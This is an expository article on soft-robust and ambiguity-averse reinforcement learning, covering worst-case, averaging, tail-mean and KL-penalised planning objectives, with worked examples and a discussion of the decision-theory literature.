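# Soft-Robust and Ambiguity-Averse Reinforcement Learning

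## Planning when several models of the world are plausible

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a program that recommends treatments, learns from rewards how to act over many steps. To plan, the agent needs a model that fully specifies how its environment responds to each action. Limited data usually fit more than one such model. Soft-robust and ambiguity-averse reinforcement learning is the study of agents that consider several plausible models when choosing their actions.

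When several models are plausible, the two simplest ways to plan are to maximise the average return over the models and to maximise the return under the worst of them. Most methods lie between the two. Many come from decision theory, where economists and statisticians worked on the same problem decades before anyone used the results to train an agent. These methods are of practical interest where using a wrong model has serious consequences. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a policy can perform far worse than planned when the transition probabilities used to compute it are wrong, and they give healthcare and vehicle routing as examples of high-stakes uses.

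### States, actions and the Bellman equation

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a next state at random. The probabilities of moving to each state, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. In a medical problem the states might be a patient's possible conditions and the actions the available treatments.

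The process may run forever, so a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, keeps the total reward finite. A reward received t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received in ten steps counts as about 0.35 now. The return of a policy under a model is the expected discounted sum of rewards if that model is true.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history of states and actions so far, while a stationary policy depends only on the current state. Searching directly for the policy with the highest return is awkward, because the return involves products of probabilities from different steps. The standard way round this is the value function V(s), the expected discounted reward from state s onwards. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

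V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the transition probability and r is the reward. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states, when the agent takes the best available action. Once the agent knows V, it only has to look one step ahead to choose an action, even though the problem has infinitely many steps.

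The agent can find V by starting from any guess, substituting it into the right-hand side of the equation to get a better guess, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 22 rounds cut the error tenfold. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the equation has exactly one solution, and that an agent that always takes an action attaining the maximum does as well as possible from every starting state. Such an agent needs neither memory nor randomisation. Solving a long problem one step at a time like this is called dynamic programming.

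One of Grand-Clément's examples has three states. From a start state, the agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. The second swaps these probabilities. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, leaving the bad state gives 0, and the agent then goes back to the start. The value of the start state is γ/(1 − γ²) times the probability of reaching the good state, so the agent should always take the first action if p is above one half and the second if p is below. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the first action gives a return of 3.79.

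All of this assumes that the agent knows p. Suppose p could be either 0.8 or 0.2. An agent that always takes the first action then gets 3.79 in one case and 0.95 in the other. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin on every visit gets 2.37 in both. (A policy with memory can improve on this if p stays fixed, since the agent can try an action, see where it leads and adjust.) The Bellman equation can't rank these policies, because it takes one set of transition probabilities as given. Ranking them requires a separate criterion for trading off a return of 3.79 under one model against 0.95 under another.

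### Known randomness and unknown probabilities

The example contains two kinds of uncertainty. Even an agent that knows p can't be sure where its next move will land, which decision theorists call risk. Being unsure of p is ambiguity. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921, but for decades it was unclear whether the distinction affected behaviour, because a person who doesn't know a probability can still guess it and bet on the guess.

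*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a thought experiment with two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, so anywhere from 0 to 100 of them may be red. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. A person names a colour, draws a ball from one urn and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't care which colour they bet on within a single urn, but most prefer to draw from Urn II, whether they are betting on red or on black.

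No single guess about Urn I can explain that pair of preferences. Someone who would rather bet on red from Urn II than from Urn I must think that fewer than half the balls in Urn I are red, and if they also prefer Urn II for black, they must think that fewer than half are black. Both can't be true, because every ball in Urn I is red or black. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the preferences either, because each bet pays $100 or nothing, so only the chance of winning could matter.

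Ellsberg tried these questions on some of the leading decision theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu gave answers consistent with a single probability. Others thought about the contradiction and kept their preference anyway, including Leonard Savage, whose own axioms rule that preference out. In Ellsberg's account, these people acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implied, without actually expecting the worst. He turned this into what would now be called an intermediate rule, which mixes the expected payoff at the best estimate with the lowest expected payoff over all the distributions that still seem reasonable. The less confidence a person has in the estimate, the more the lowest payoff counts.

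The urn experiments are weaker evidence about human psychology than they appear. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) gave 27 subjects a choice between an urn with a known 49% chance of winning and an urn of green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Subjects would see two draws from the unknown urn before the bet, and they had to state in advance how they would bet after each possible pair. Seventeen chose the known urn whenever the two draws differed in colour. They would have done better to bet on whichever colour came first. Green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so after a mixed pair this plan wins 50% of the time under every composition. In all, 18 of the 27 subjects chose plans that some alternative beats under every composition. Such choices are inconsistent with the classical theories of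 ambiguity aversion as well as with expected utility.

So people may prefer the known urn for reasons other than those in the formulas economists built to explain the preference. This matters less for designing an agent than it might seem, because whether the agent should be averse to ambiguity depends on how the aversion affects its returns. The urn example still shows that a single probability can't represent every considered preference.

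A conventional learning agent has no such aversion. Bayes-optimal agents hold a prior over models and maximise the expected return under it, and *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) describes them as neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. With a symmetric prior over Urn I, such an agent would be indifferent between the urns. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2019) applies Ellsberg's distinction to MDPs by valuing a policy in two stages. The agent first takes the expected cost under each possible model, which accounts for the known randomness. It then applies a cautious valuation only to how that cost varies between models.

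### Averaging and the worst-case rule

The model set contains the models that the agent treats as plausible. The weights are a probability distribution over the model set, often a Bayesian posterior, which describes the agent's beliefs after updating on its data.

A small example is useful for comparing rules. The agent can do nothing, for a return of 0, or it can act. Acting returns +10 under models with a total weight of 0.9 and −50 under one other model, which has weight 0.1.

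Averaging means choosing the policy with the highest weighted mean return. Acting has a mean return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is more than the 0 from doing nothing, so the agent acts. The worst-case rule, also called maxmin or the robust rule, means choosing the policy with the highest minimum return over the model set. The lowest return from acting is −50, so the agent does nothing.

Suppose there is only one model, in which acting yields a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 50 with probability 0.1. The expected return is +4. Because there is only one model, the average and the minimum over models are the same, so both agents act. The worst-case rule therefore penalizes uncertainty about the probabilities, but not randomness whose probabilities are known.

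The distinction matters when plays are repeated, even though the numbers are the same in both versions. With known odds, a thousand independent plays average roughly +4 each, because the gains offset the losses. If instead one fixed but unknown model is true, the expected result is either +10 on every play or −50 on every play, and more plays don't offset the losses in the bad case. A company that installs the averaging agent at a thousand sites has a 10% chance of losing at every one of them.

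The usual complaint against averaging is that it accepts a small chance of disaster whenever the ordinary gains are large enough to outweigh it in expectation. In the example, the agent would act unless the loss under the bad model exceeded 90.

The opposite objection applies to worst-case planning, which ignores the models' weights. The agent would still do nothing if the −50 model had a weight of one in a million, or if the payoff were +10,000 under every other model. Because a single pessimistic model can determine the agent's choice, the real decision rests with whoever chose which models to include. Nobody has a principled way to justify including a model with weight 0.001 but excluding one with weight 0.0009.

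Despite this, the worst-case rule has had the most attention in sequential planning, where it is studied through robust Markov decision processes (MDPs). In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that the true transition probabilities lie in some set, typically one that the designer estimates from data, and it plans for the least favourable member of that set. The problem resembles a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the model. Economists use the same picture for their own version of the rule, the maxmin expected utility of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989). *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) compares maxmin expected utility to a contest with a malignant Nature.

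Planning for the worst case is attractive partly for computational reasons. If the transition probabilities at each state can vary independently of those at other states (a "rectangular" model set), a version of the Bellman equation still holds under mild technical conditions. In the simplest case, where the probabilities for different actions can also vary independently, the agent finds each action's lowest expected value over the plausible probabilities, takes the highest of these values across actions, and repeats as before.

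But assuming independence can make an agent more cautious than its evidence warrants. A delivery robot might have one model in which the bridge is slow and the tunnel is fast, and another in which the reverse is true. A rectangular set containing both models must also contain one in which the bridge and tunnel are both slow, so the robot may plan against that combination even if no data support it.

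### Rules in between

Bariletto and colleagues point out that, under the maxmin rule, the size of the set of models reflects both how little the decision-maker knows and how cautious the decision-maker is. A designer who wants a less cautious agent must therefore shrink the set, which means declaring that some models are no longer plausible.

The α-maxmin rule adds a second dial. It values a policy at

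α × (lowest return over the model set) + (1 − α) × (highest return over the model set)

with α between 0 and 1. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, trace it to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. At α = 1 it is the worst-case rule. Sources disagree about which end is which. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) puts α on the worst case, as here, while *Feeling Optimistic?* (2023), which applies the rule to MDPs with several transition models, puts it on the best.

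In the running example, acting is worth −50α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 60α, so the agent acts only if α is below 1/6. Even a weight of 1/5 on the worst case is enough to make it stay put.

The rule's main weakness is that this sum leaves out the weights 0.9 and 0.1. With only two distinct returns, α takes the place of the bad model's weight, so at α = 0.1 the valuation equals the average, +4. Below 0.1 the agent is more optimistic than an averaging agent, so α-maxmin is an intermediate rule only for part of its range. An extreme best case can also distort the valuation as much as an extreme worst case. Adding one far-fetched model under which acting returns +1,000, however small its weight, raises the threshold from 1/6 to about 0.95, so even an agent with α = 0.9, which looks very cautious, now acts.

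The range of probabilities an agent considers plausible and its ambiguity aversion, α, are also less separate than they appear. Suppose a bet pays 1 if some event happens. An agent that puts the event's probability between 1/6 and 5/6 and uses α = 3/4 values the bet at 3/4 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 5/6 = 1/3. An agent with a narrower range, 1/3 to 2/3, and α = 1 also values it at 1/3. Frick and colleagues use these figures in a three-state example where the two agents always make the same choices, so an observer could not tell from their behaviour which one is less certain and which is more averse.

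A planning agent faces a further difficulty. Suppose that both agents learn that one of the other two states is impossible, and that each updates every belief in its set by Bayes's rule. The first now values the same bet at about 0.44 and the second at 0.50. The agents began with identical preferences, but new information made their preferences differ, and in reinforcement learning new information arrives at every step. Only the mixture has problems of this sort. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* concerns an agent that must decide when to stop a process. There, neither the pure worst case nor the pure best case leads the agent to make a plan that it later wants to abandon.

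Other rules from decision theory use the agent's weights on the models. Mean plus tail mean blends the average return over all the models with the average over the worst fraction of them. The penalised worst case lets an imaginary adversary shift weight towards bad models, with a penalty that grows as the weights move further from the agent's own. Smooth ambiguity passes each model's return through a curved function, so that a shortfall counts for more than an equal gain, and then averages the results. If new data cut the weight of the −50 model from 0.1 to 0.001, the value of acting would rise under all three rules, at any setting short of the pure worst case, but would not change under α-maxmin.

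## What "soft-robust" means: averages, tail means and penalties

Researchers use the term "soft-robust", which comes from optimisation theory, for three different objectives. Standard robust optimisation gives one guarantee that covers a whole set of possible distributions. Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown (2010), in *A Soft Robust Model for Optimization Under Ambiguity*, let the level of protection vary smoothly across the set, which amounts to a worst case with a penalty. In reinforcement learning, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, used the term for a plain average over models, which involves no caution about models. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, used it for a weighted sum of the mean return and the tail mean, the average return over the worst fraction of the models.

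These objectives differ in how freely an imagined adversary can shift weight from one model to another after the agent has committed to a policy. Under the plain average, the adversary can't shift any weight. Under the mean plus tail mean, the adversary can raise a model's weight, but only up to a fixed multiple. The penalised version sets no such limit, but the adversary's penalty grows the further the weights move. Under the worst-case rule, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst model without penalty.

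### A plain average over models

Derman and colleagues wanted an agent less timid than a worst-case planner. Their example is a person who can found a startup, which may make a fortune or end in bankruptcy, or teach in a school for a low but safe income. They value a policy π at

Σ over models m of w(m) × J(π, m)

where w(m) is the weight of model m and J(π, m) is the average reward per step that the policy earns in the long run if m is true. Apart from the use of reward per step instead of a discounted sum, this is simply averaging, so acting in the running example (+10 with weight 0.9, −50 with weight 0.1) is again worth +4.

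The agent can still look cautious, because the designer chooses the weights and can favor pessimistic models. In the numerical version of the startup problem, the startup gains 100,000 if it succeeds and loses 100,000 if it fails. Teaching pays 2,000 or nothing, and an intermediate option pays 5,000 or loses 100. All three have the same chance of success, which is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8 depending on which of the agent's five models is used. One of the weightings that Derman and colleagues used puts nearly half the weight on 0.1, which gives a mean chance of 0.368. At that chance the startup is worth −26,400, teaching 736 and the intermediate option about 1,777, so the agent chooses the intermediate option. An agent that trusted the nominal model, with a chance of 0.8, would value the startup at 60,000 and choose it.

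These two agents differ only in their beliefs. If the weights raised the mean chance above about 0.51, the averaging agent would found the startup too, however much weight remained on a chance of 0.1. Derman and colleagues present this as flexibility, since a designer who wants more robustness can put more weight on the pessimistic models. But the weights then have to represent both what the agent believes and how cautious it should be, and the size of the model set has the same problem under the maxmin rule. In their experiments, Derman and colleagues drew the weights at random, so the weights didn't represent beliefs.

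### Fixed and redrawn models

Derman and colleagues' algorithm plans in a single averaged model, whose transition probabilities are the weighted means of those in the model set. They state that this gives the same answer as evaluating the policy under each model separately and averaging the results. Whether this is right depends on how, if at all, the unknown model changes over time.

The true model may be unknown but fixed, drawn once at the start and kept for the whole run, or it may be drawn afresh from the weights at every step. Lobo and colleagues call the first case static uncertainty and the second dynamic uncertainty. The mass of a robot's arm is fixed but perhaps unknown, while gusts of wind are closer to a fresh draw each time.

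When models are redrawn, the chance of each move is the weighted mean of its chances under the different models, whatever happened earlier. A run therefore has the same distribution as a run in the averaged model, so maximising the average over models is ordinary planning with known probabilities, and the Bellman equation applies unchanged. Similarly, suppose someone refilled Ellsberg's Urn I with a new random mixture before every draw. If the mixtures favoured neither colour, each draw would be an independent 50% bet, and a bettor could not distinguish the urn from Urn II. The plain average therefore contains no ambiguity aversion when models are redrawn.

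With a fixed unknown model, the equality fails. Suppose an agent in a two-state chain earns 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and returns from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.5. The probability p of leaving state 1 is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal weights. The long-run share of time in state 1 is 0.5/(0.5 + p), which is 0.833 when p is 0.1 and 0.357 when p is 0.9, for an average of 0.595. In the averaged model, p is 0.5 and the share is 0.5.

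This chain satisfies all the conditions that Derman and colleagues impose, so it is a counterexample to their equality if the model is fixed. Discounting doesn't remove the gap. When γ = 0.9 and the chain starts in state 1, the average return over the two models is 6.32, compared with 5.5 in the averaged model.

The gap arises because the steps of a run are correlated when the model is fixed but unknown. In the averaged model, the chance of staying in state 1 for ten moves in a row is about 0.1%. With a fixed but unknown model, it is about 17%, because half the weight is on a model in which each stay has probability 0.9.

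In the proof, Derman and colleagues average the models' value equations. One term is the probability of moving to a next state multiplied by that state's value. They replace the average of this product with the product of the averages, which is valid only if the two factors are independent. In the chain they aren't, because the model that makes the agent likely to stay in state 1 also makes state 1 more valuable. For the move from state 1 back to itself in the discounted version, the average of the product is 4.07, but the product of the averages is 3.16.

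They explain in an appendix that they treat repeat visits to a state as visits to different states, each with its own independent draw, which means they assume redrawn models. Grand-Clément notes that in a problem with finitely many steps, one can give every step its own copy of the states, so that the agent visits each copy only once. If the model is known, this relabelling changes nothing, because the copies share the same probabilities. Drawing each copy's probabilities independently does change the problem, much like replacing one coin of unknown bias with a new coin for every toss.

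The equality does hold for a fixed model if no run uses the same uncertain probabilities twice and the weights are independent across states. The startup problem is such a case because the agent makes one choice per episode.

The averaged model can err in either direction, so planning in it isn't a hidden form of caution either. If the reward came in state 2 instead, the true average would be 0.405 per step, but the averaged model would still give 0.5. An agent using this model would turn down a safe 0.45 per step for the chain and earn less on average. With the reward in state 1, it would choose a safe 0.55 over a chain worth 0.595.

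*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) avoids the faulty step by defining its soft-robust objective directly on the averaged model. It also adds a term that keeps each new policy close to a reference policy. The model set consists of three versions of a simulated task. In Cartpole, for instance, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the versions differ in pole length. When the agent updates its value estimates, it gives equal weight to the next states that the three versions produce and averages over them.

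Taken literally, this objective describes a pole whose length changes at random at every step, although each pole in their tests keeps a fixed length. Mankowitz and colleagues call the resulting agent "adversarial, albeit less conservative", but the objective contains no adversary in the usual sense, because the weights stay the same whatever the agent does. Derman and colleagues also describe the weights as an adversary's distribution over models. They acknowledge that this distribution does not depend on the agent's rewards, and they leave adaptive adversaries for future work.

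Redrawing the model has the same effect when the agent is risk-averse. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) uses the entropic value, a risk-averse average that falls from the mean towards the minimum as the aversion parameter θ grows. It applies this average to the randomness within each model and then to the uncertainty between models. For redrawn models, Hau and colleagues prove that the result equals the policy's entropic value in the averaged model. The agent is still averse to variable returns, but it treats a known 50% chance the same as an unknown chance that averages 50%. Hau and colleagues chose redrawn models because these are easier to optimise, and they describe the work as a foundation for handling fixed models.

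There is also nothing to learn about the model when it changes at every step. Lobo and colleagues give the example of choosing a patient's chemotherapy dose. If the patient's response to the drug is fixed but unknown, the patient's current condition is evidence about that response, which even a stationary policy can use. But if the response is redrawn at each step, the current condition doesn't help predict how the next dose will work. A fixed unknown model is therefore often the more realistic and useful assumption, but it is much harder to plan with.

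### Mean plus tail mean

Lobo and colleagues assume a fixed unknown model. Their setting is batch reinforcement learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of recorded data and can't explore to collect more. The data give a posterior over models, and they value a policy at

(1 − λ) × mean return + λ × tail mean

with λ between 0 and 1. Both terms refer to the policy's expected returns under the different models, so the objective, like the worst-case rule, ignores known randomness.

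To find the tail mean, sort the models by the policy's return, take the lowest ones until their weights add up to q, and average over those. If a model straddles the boundary, only the part of its weight that fits counts. An equivalent formula is more convenient in optimisation:

tail mean = max over b of [ b − (1/q) × mean of max(b − return, 0) ]

The best cutoff b is the return that separates the worst fraction q from the rest. The formula starts at the cutoff and subtracts the average shortfall below it among those worst models. In finance the same quantity is known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. (Lobo and colleagues write 1 − α for q, so their α of 0.95 means the worst 5%.)

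In the running example with q = 0.1, the worst tenth of the weight is exactly the bad model, so the tail mean is −50. Acting is then worth 4(1 − λ) − 50λ = 4 − 54λ. The agent stops acting once λ exceeds 2/27, or about 0.07, and at λ = 0.5 the value of acting is −23. A larger q makes the tail less severe, because it brings in models under which acting returns +10:

| q | Tail mean of acting | The agent acts if λ is below |
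|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −50 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | −20 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | −10 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.67 |

Setting λ = 0 or q = 1 gives averaging. With λ = 1 and q no larger than the worst model's weight, the objective is the worst-case rule. In between, the value depends on the weights. Suppose q = 0.1 and new data cut the bad model's weight from 0.1 to 0.001. The worst tenth then consists almost entirely of good models, so the tail mean rises from −50 to 9.4 and the value at λ = 0.5 rises from −23 to 9.67.

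### The same objective as a limited worst case

Lobo and colleagues prove that this weighted sum equals a minimum over alternative weights. The adversary replaces each weight w(m) with a new weight ξ(m), chosen to make the policy's mean return as low as possible. The new weights must still add up to 1, and for every model they must satisfy

(1 − λ) × w(m) ≤ ξ(m) ≤ [ (1 − λ) + λ/q ] × w(m)

The upper limit comes from the tail mean. Averaging over only the worst tenth of the models multiplies their weights by ten and sets the others to zero. The rest of the objective, with share 1 − λ, keeps the original weights, so no model's weight can fall below 1 − λ times its starting value.

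With q = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the largest multiple is 5.5. The adversary raises the bad model's weight from 0.1 to 0.55 and leaves 0.45 for the others, so acting is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 50 = −23, as before. At λ = 2/27, the largest multiple is 5/3, which raises the bad model's weight to 1/6, the weight at which an averaging agent would be indifferent between acting and doing nothing.

The limit addresses the main objection to worst-case planning, which is that a single far-fetched model can determine the agent's choice. If the −50 model had a weight of one in a million, the adversary in this example could raise that weight only to 5.5 in a million, which would lower the value of acting by less than a thousandth. The agent's choices therefore depend much less on which improbable models the designer includes. A far-fetched model still matters if its losses are enormous, as it does under plain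 averaging.

The use of a worst case over weights predates this objective. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the most adverse distribution over models that agrees with the prior information. This is Derman and colleagues' plain average if only one distribution is admissible, and the worst-case rule if every distribution is. The limits above define a set in between. Xu and Mannor reduce the problem to a standard robust MDP, which a computer can solve efficiently. Lobo and colleagues point out that this reduction assumes the agent visits each state only once per episode. As in the chain, the assumption can fail when a fixed but unknown model governs repeated visits. They prove that finding the best policy when the model is fixed but unknown is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely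 to exist.

### Why not use a percentile?

The most common cautious objective for this kind of problem has been a percentile. At a confidence level of 95%, for example, a policy's score is the highest return y that it achieves or exceeds under models with at least 95% of the total weight. The agent looks for the policy with the highest score. This objective is easy to explain to a client or a regulator, but it uses very little of the information in the posterior.

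In the running example at 85% confidence, acting has a percentile value of +10, because it returns +10 under models with a total weight of 0.9. This is higher than the average of +4, so the percentile doesn't fall between the worst case and the average here. It would remain +10 even if the loss under the bad model were 50 million. The tail mean with q = 0.15 is −30, but it falls to −3,330 if the loss grows from 50 to 5,000.

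At 95% confidence the value of acting drops to −50, and the gains now have no effect on it. It would still be −50 if acting returned +10,000 under all the other models. Lobo and colleagues criticize the percentile for leaving out both the returns below it and the mean. An agent that uses it has no reason to prefer one of two policies with the same percentile, even if that policy has a far higher mean.

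The usual way of computing such policies also tends to make them more cautious than the percentile requires. Designers build a set of models that contains, say, 95% of the posterior, then plan for the worst case within it. This guarantees the promised return, but the set is often much larger than necessary. The tail mean is never higher than the matching percentile, so a policy with a good tail mean also has a good percentile.

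### Post-decision surprise

A planning agent chooses a policy and estimates its return. Lobo and colleagues define post-decision surprise as the policy's true return minus this estimate, so the surprise is negative when the policy does worse than estimated.

An agent that chooses the policy with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that policy's value, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose that two policies are both worth 0, and that each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. At least one estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate averages +0.5, although the chosen policy is worth 0. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It is especially harmful in reinforcement learning because the most uncertain estimates are the most likely to be far too high, which leads the agent towards the parts of the environment it knows least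 about.

Lobo and colleagues prove that with a fixed unknown model and λ = 0, the expected surprise is exactly zero. The agent's posterior gives the probability, given the data, that each model is the true one, so a policy's mean return under the posterior is both the agent's estimate and what the policy will earn on average. This holds for every policy, including the one the agent chooses as best. When λ is above 0, the expected surprise is zero or positive, because the tail mean can't exceed the mean. In the running example, with q = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the agent values acting at 1.3 and earns 4 on average.

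At λ = 0, the agent avoids disappointment by averaging correctly over fixed models, without any aversion to ambiguity. An agent that plans in the averaged model can still be disappointed. In the two-state chain with the reward in state 2, it expects 0.5 per step but earns 0.405 on average. With the reward in state 1, it would earn more than it expects, but an agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate is more likely to choose one it has overrated.

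A simulation by Lobo and colleagues shows the same pattern. They generated random problems with five states and three actions, and gave each agent 100 transitions recorded from a random policy. Agents that planned with the observed frequencies consistently earned lower returns than they had predicted. Planning in the averaged posterior model reduced this shortfall slightly, and averaging over fixed models eliminated it.

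In both the theorem and the simulation, the true model comes from the same prior that the agent uses. This is a strong condition, since real priors are usually rough guesses. Suppose the agent gives the −50 model a weight of 0.01, but that model is true in one case out of ten. An averaging agent then expects 9.4 from acting and earns 4 on average. With q = 0.1, an agent with λ = 0.5 expects 6.7, which is still too high, and one with λ = 1 expects exactly 4. The agent's estimate can't be too high on average as long as the true frequencies of the models lie within the limits on reweighting. With q = 0.1, those limits allow for a weight that is too low by a factor of ten only when λ = 1.

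## Penalising the adversary by KL divergence

A penalty removes the fixed limit that the mean plus tail mean puts on an imagined adversary, and makes the adversary pay for every change instead. Most work on such penalties in reinforcement learning also replaces the weighted set of models with a single reference model, which the designer estimates from data or takes from a simulator. The adversary can choose any transition probabilities it likes, and it chooses them to minimise

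expected return + (1/θ) × KL divergence from the reference model

For a distribution q and a reference distribution p, the KL divergence is the sum of q(i) × log(q(i)/p(i)) over the outcomes i. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The penalty is added to the expected return that the adversary tries to minimise, so the adversary makes a change only if it lowers the expected return by more than it adds to the penalty. When θ is close to 0, the penalty for any change is so large that the adversary leaves the reference model almost alone. As θ grows, the penalty shrinks and the value falls towards the worst that the reference model allows. It can't fall further, because the divergence is infinite if the adversary gives any probability to a transition that the reference model rules out.

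Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, call this problem a soft robust MDP, which is close to what "soft-robust" first meant in optimisation theory. Others call it a penalised or regularised robust MDP. The penalty doesn't have to be a KL divergence. A standard robust MDP, which puts a hard limit on the adversary, is the special case where the penalty is zero for models within some distance of the reference and infinite for all others.

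### Multiplier and variational preferences

Economists reached the same objective by weakening the axioms of expected utility. One of these axioms, independence, requires that if someone prefers option f to option g, mixing each with the same third option doesn't reverse the preference. But mixing can also be a hedge, since someone who splits the stake evenly between red and black in Ellsberg's Urn I gets $50 whatever the urn contains.

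Bariletto and colleagues describe how Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) weakened independence even further than Gilboa and Schmeidler had done for the maxmin rule. They kept the assumption that a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture at least as much as either. Their "variational preferences" value an option at

minimum over distributions Q of [ expected utility under Q + c(Q) ]

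where c(Q) is a cost. The maxmin rule is the case in which the cost is zero inside a set and infinite outside it. A cost that grows with the divergence from a reference distribution gives the approach of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent (2001). With KL divergence as the cost, economists call these multiplier preferences, because 1/θ acts like a Lagrange multiplier, the price of relaxing a constraint. They describe a person who has a best estimate but doesn't fully trust it.

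### From the penalty to the entropic value

The adversary's problem has an exact solution. Let v(i) be the value of outcome i and p(i) its reference probability. Let Z be the sum of p(i) × exp(−θ v(i)), and define a new distribution

q*(i) = p(i) × exp(−θ v(i)) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives v(i) = −(1/θ) log Z − (1/θ) log(q*(i)/p(i)). Substituting this into the adversary's objective gives, for any distribution q,

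Σ q(i) v(i) + (1/θ) KL(q, p) = −(1/θ) log Z + (1/θ) KL(q, q*)

The adversary affects only the last term, which is never negative and is zero only if q = q*. The minimum is therefore −(1/θ) log Z, which is the entropic value. The adversary reaches it by reweighting each outcome in proportion to exp(−θ × value).

Suppose an action leads to a next state worth +10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth −50 with probability 0.1. At θ = 0.02, Z is 0.9 × exp(−0.2) + 0.1 × exp(1) = 1.0087, so the action is worth −50 × log(1.0087), or about −0.43. The adversary raises the bad state's probability to 0.272/1.0087, or about 0.27. This lowers the expected value from 4 to −6.17, and the penalty adds back 5.74.

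| θ | Bad state's probability | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 4.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | −11.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | −27.19 |

An agent that could get 0 by doing nothing would stop acting once θ exceeded about 0.018.

The adversary multiplies the odds of the bad state by exp(θ × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two states' values. Here the gap is 60, so the odds are multiplied by 3.3. Because this multiple grows exponentially with the gap, the penalty does little to stop a far-fetched scenario from dominating the valuation when its loss is large. If the bad state were worth −1,000 and had a probability of one in a million, the adversary would raise that probability to 0.998 at θ = 0.02. The action would then be valued at −309, although its expected value is almost exactly 10. The mean plus tail mean prevents this by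 limiting how far the adversary can reweight outcomes.

### A penalty or a hard limit

With a hard limit, the adversary can choose any distribution whose KL divergence from the reference is at most ε, and pays nothing for it. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives the solution to this version as well:

lowest expected value = max over θ of [ entropic value at θ − ε/θ ]

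In the example, a hard limit of 0.115 on the KL divergence leads to the same distribution as a penalty with θ = 0.02, giving the bad state a probability of 0.27. But the agent values the action at −6.17 instead of −0.43, because the value no longer includes the KL penalty. An agent facing a hard limit also has to search for the best θ for every state and action each time it updates its values, whereas with a penalty the designer fixes θ once. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes risk-sensitive control as a robust problem with the multiplier set in advance.

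A hard limit and a penalty that have the same effect at one state generally have different effects at others. Suppose the bad state is worth +9, so almost nothing is at stake. An adversary with a limit of 0.115 still raises that state's probability from 0.100 to 0.27, because it incurs no penalty for changes within the limit. With a penalty at θ = 0.02, the adversary raises the probability only to 0.102. The penalised adversary concentrates its changes where they do the most damage.

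On the other hand, a designer can give a hard limit a statistical meaning, for instance by making it just wide enough to contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. θ has no comparable interpretation, and its effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues recommend the penalty mainly when nobody has specified a set of plausible models.

### The equivalence theorem

Over many steps, the adversary chooses new probabilities at every state and action and pays the penalty each time. The Bellman equation then changes in only one place, where the entropic value replaces the ordinary average over next states:

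V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − (γ/θ) × log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θ V(s′)) ]

Here P is the reference model. Value iteration still multiplies the largest error by at most γ each round, so the problem is about as easy to solve as an ordinary one.

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result for convex risk measures. Such a measure scores the risk of a random value and meets three conditions. The risk must not increase when every possible value rises, it must fall by exactly m when every value rises by m, and the risk of a weighted average of random values must be no higher than the same weighted average of their risks. A duality theorem of Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied matches each convex risk measure with a penalty on distributions. Zhang and colleagues show that an agent that applies the risk measure at each step and an agent that faces an adversary subject to the matching penalty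 assign the same value to every stationary policy, and have the same optimal values. Some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, and the adversary gains nothing by varying its choices over time.

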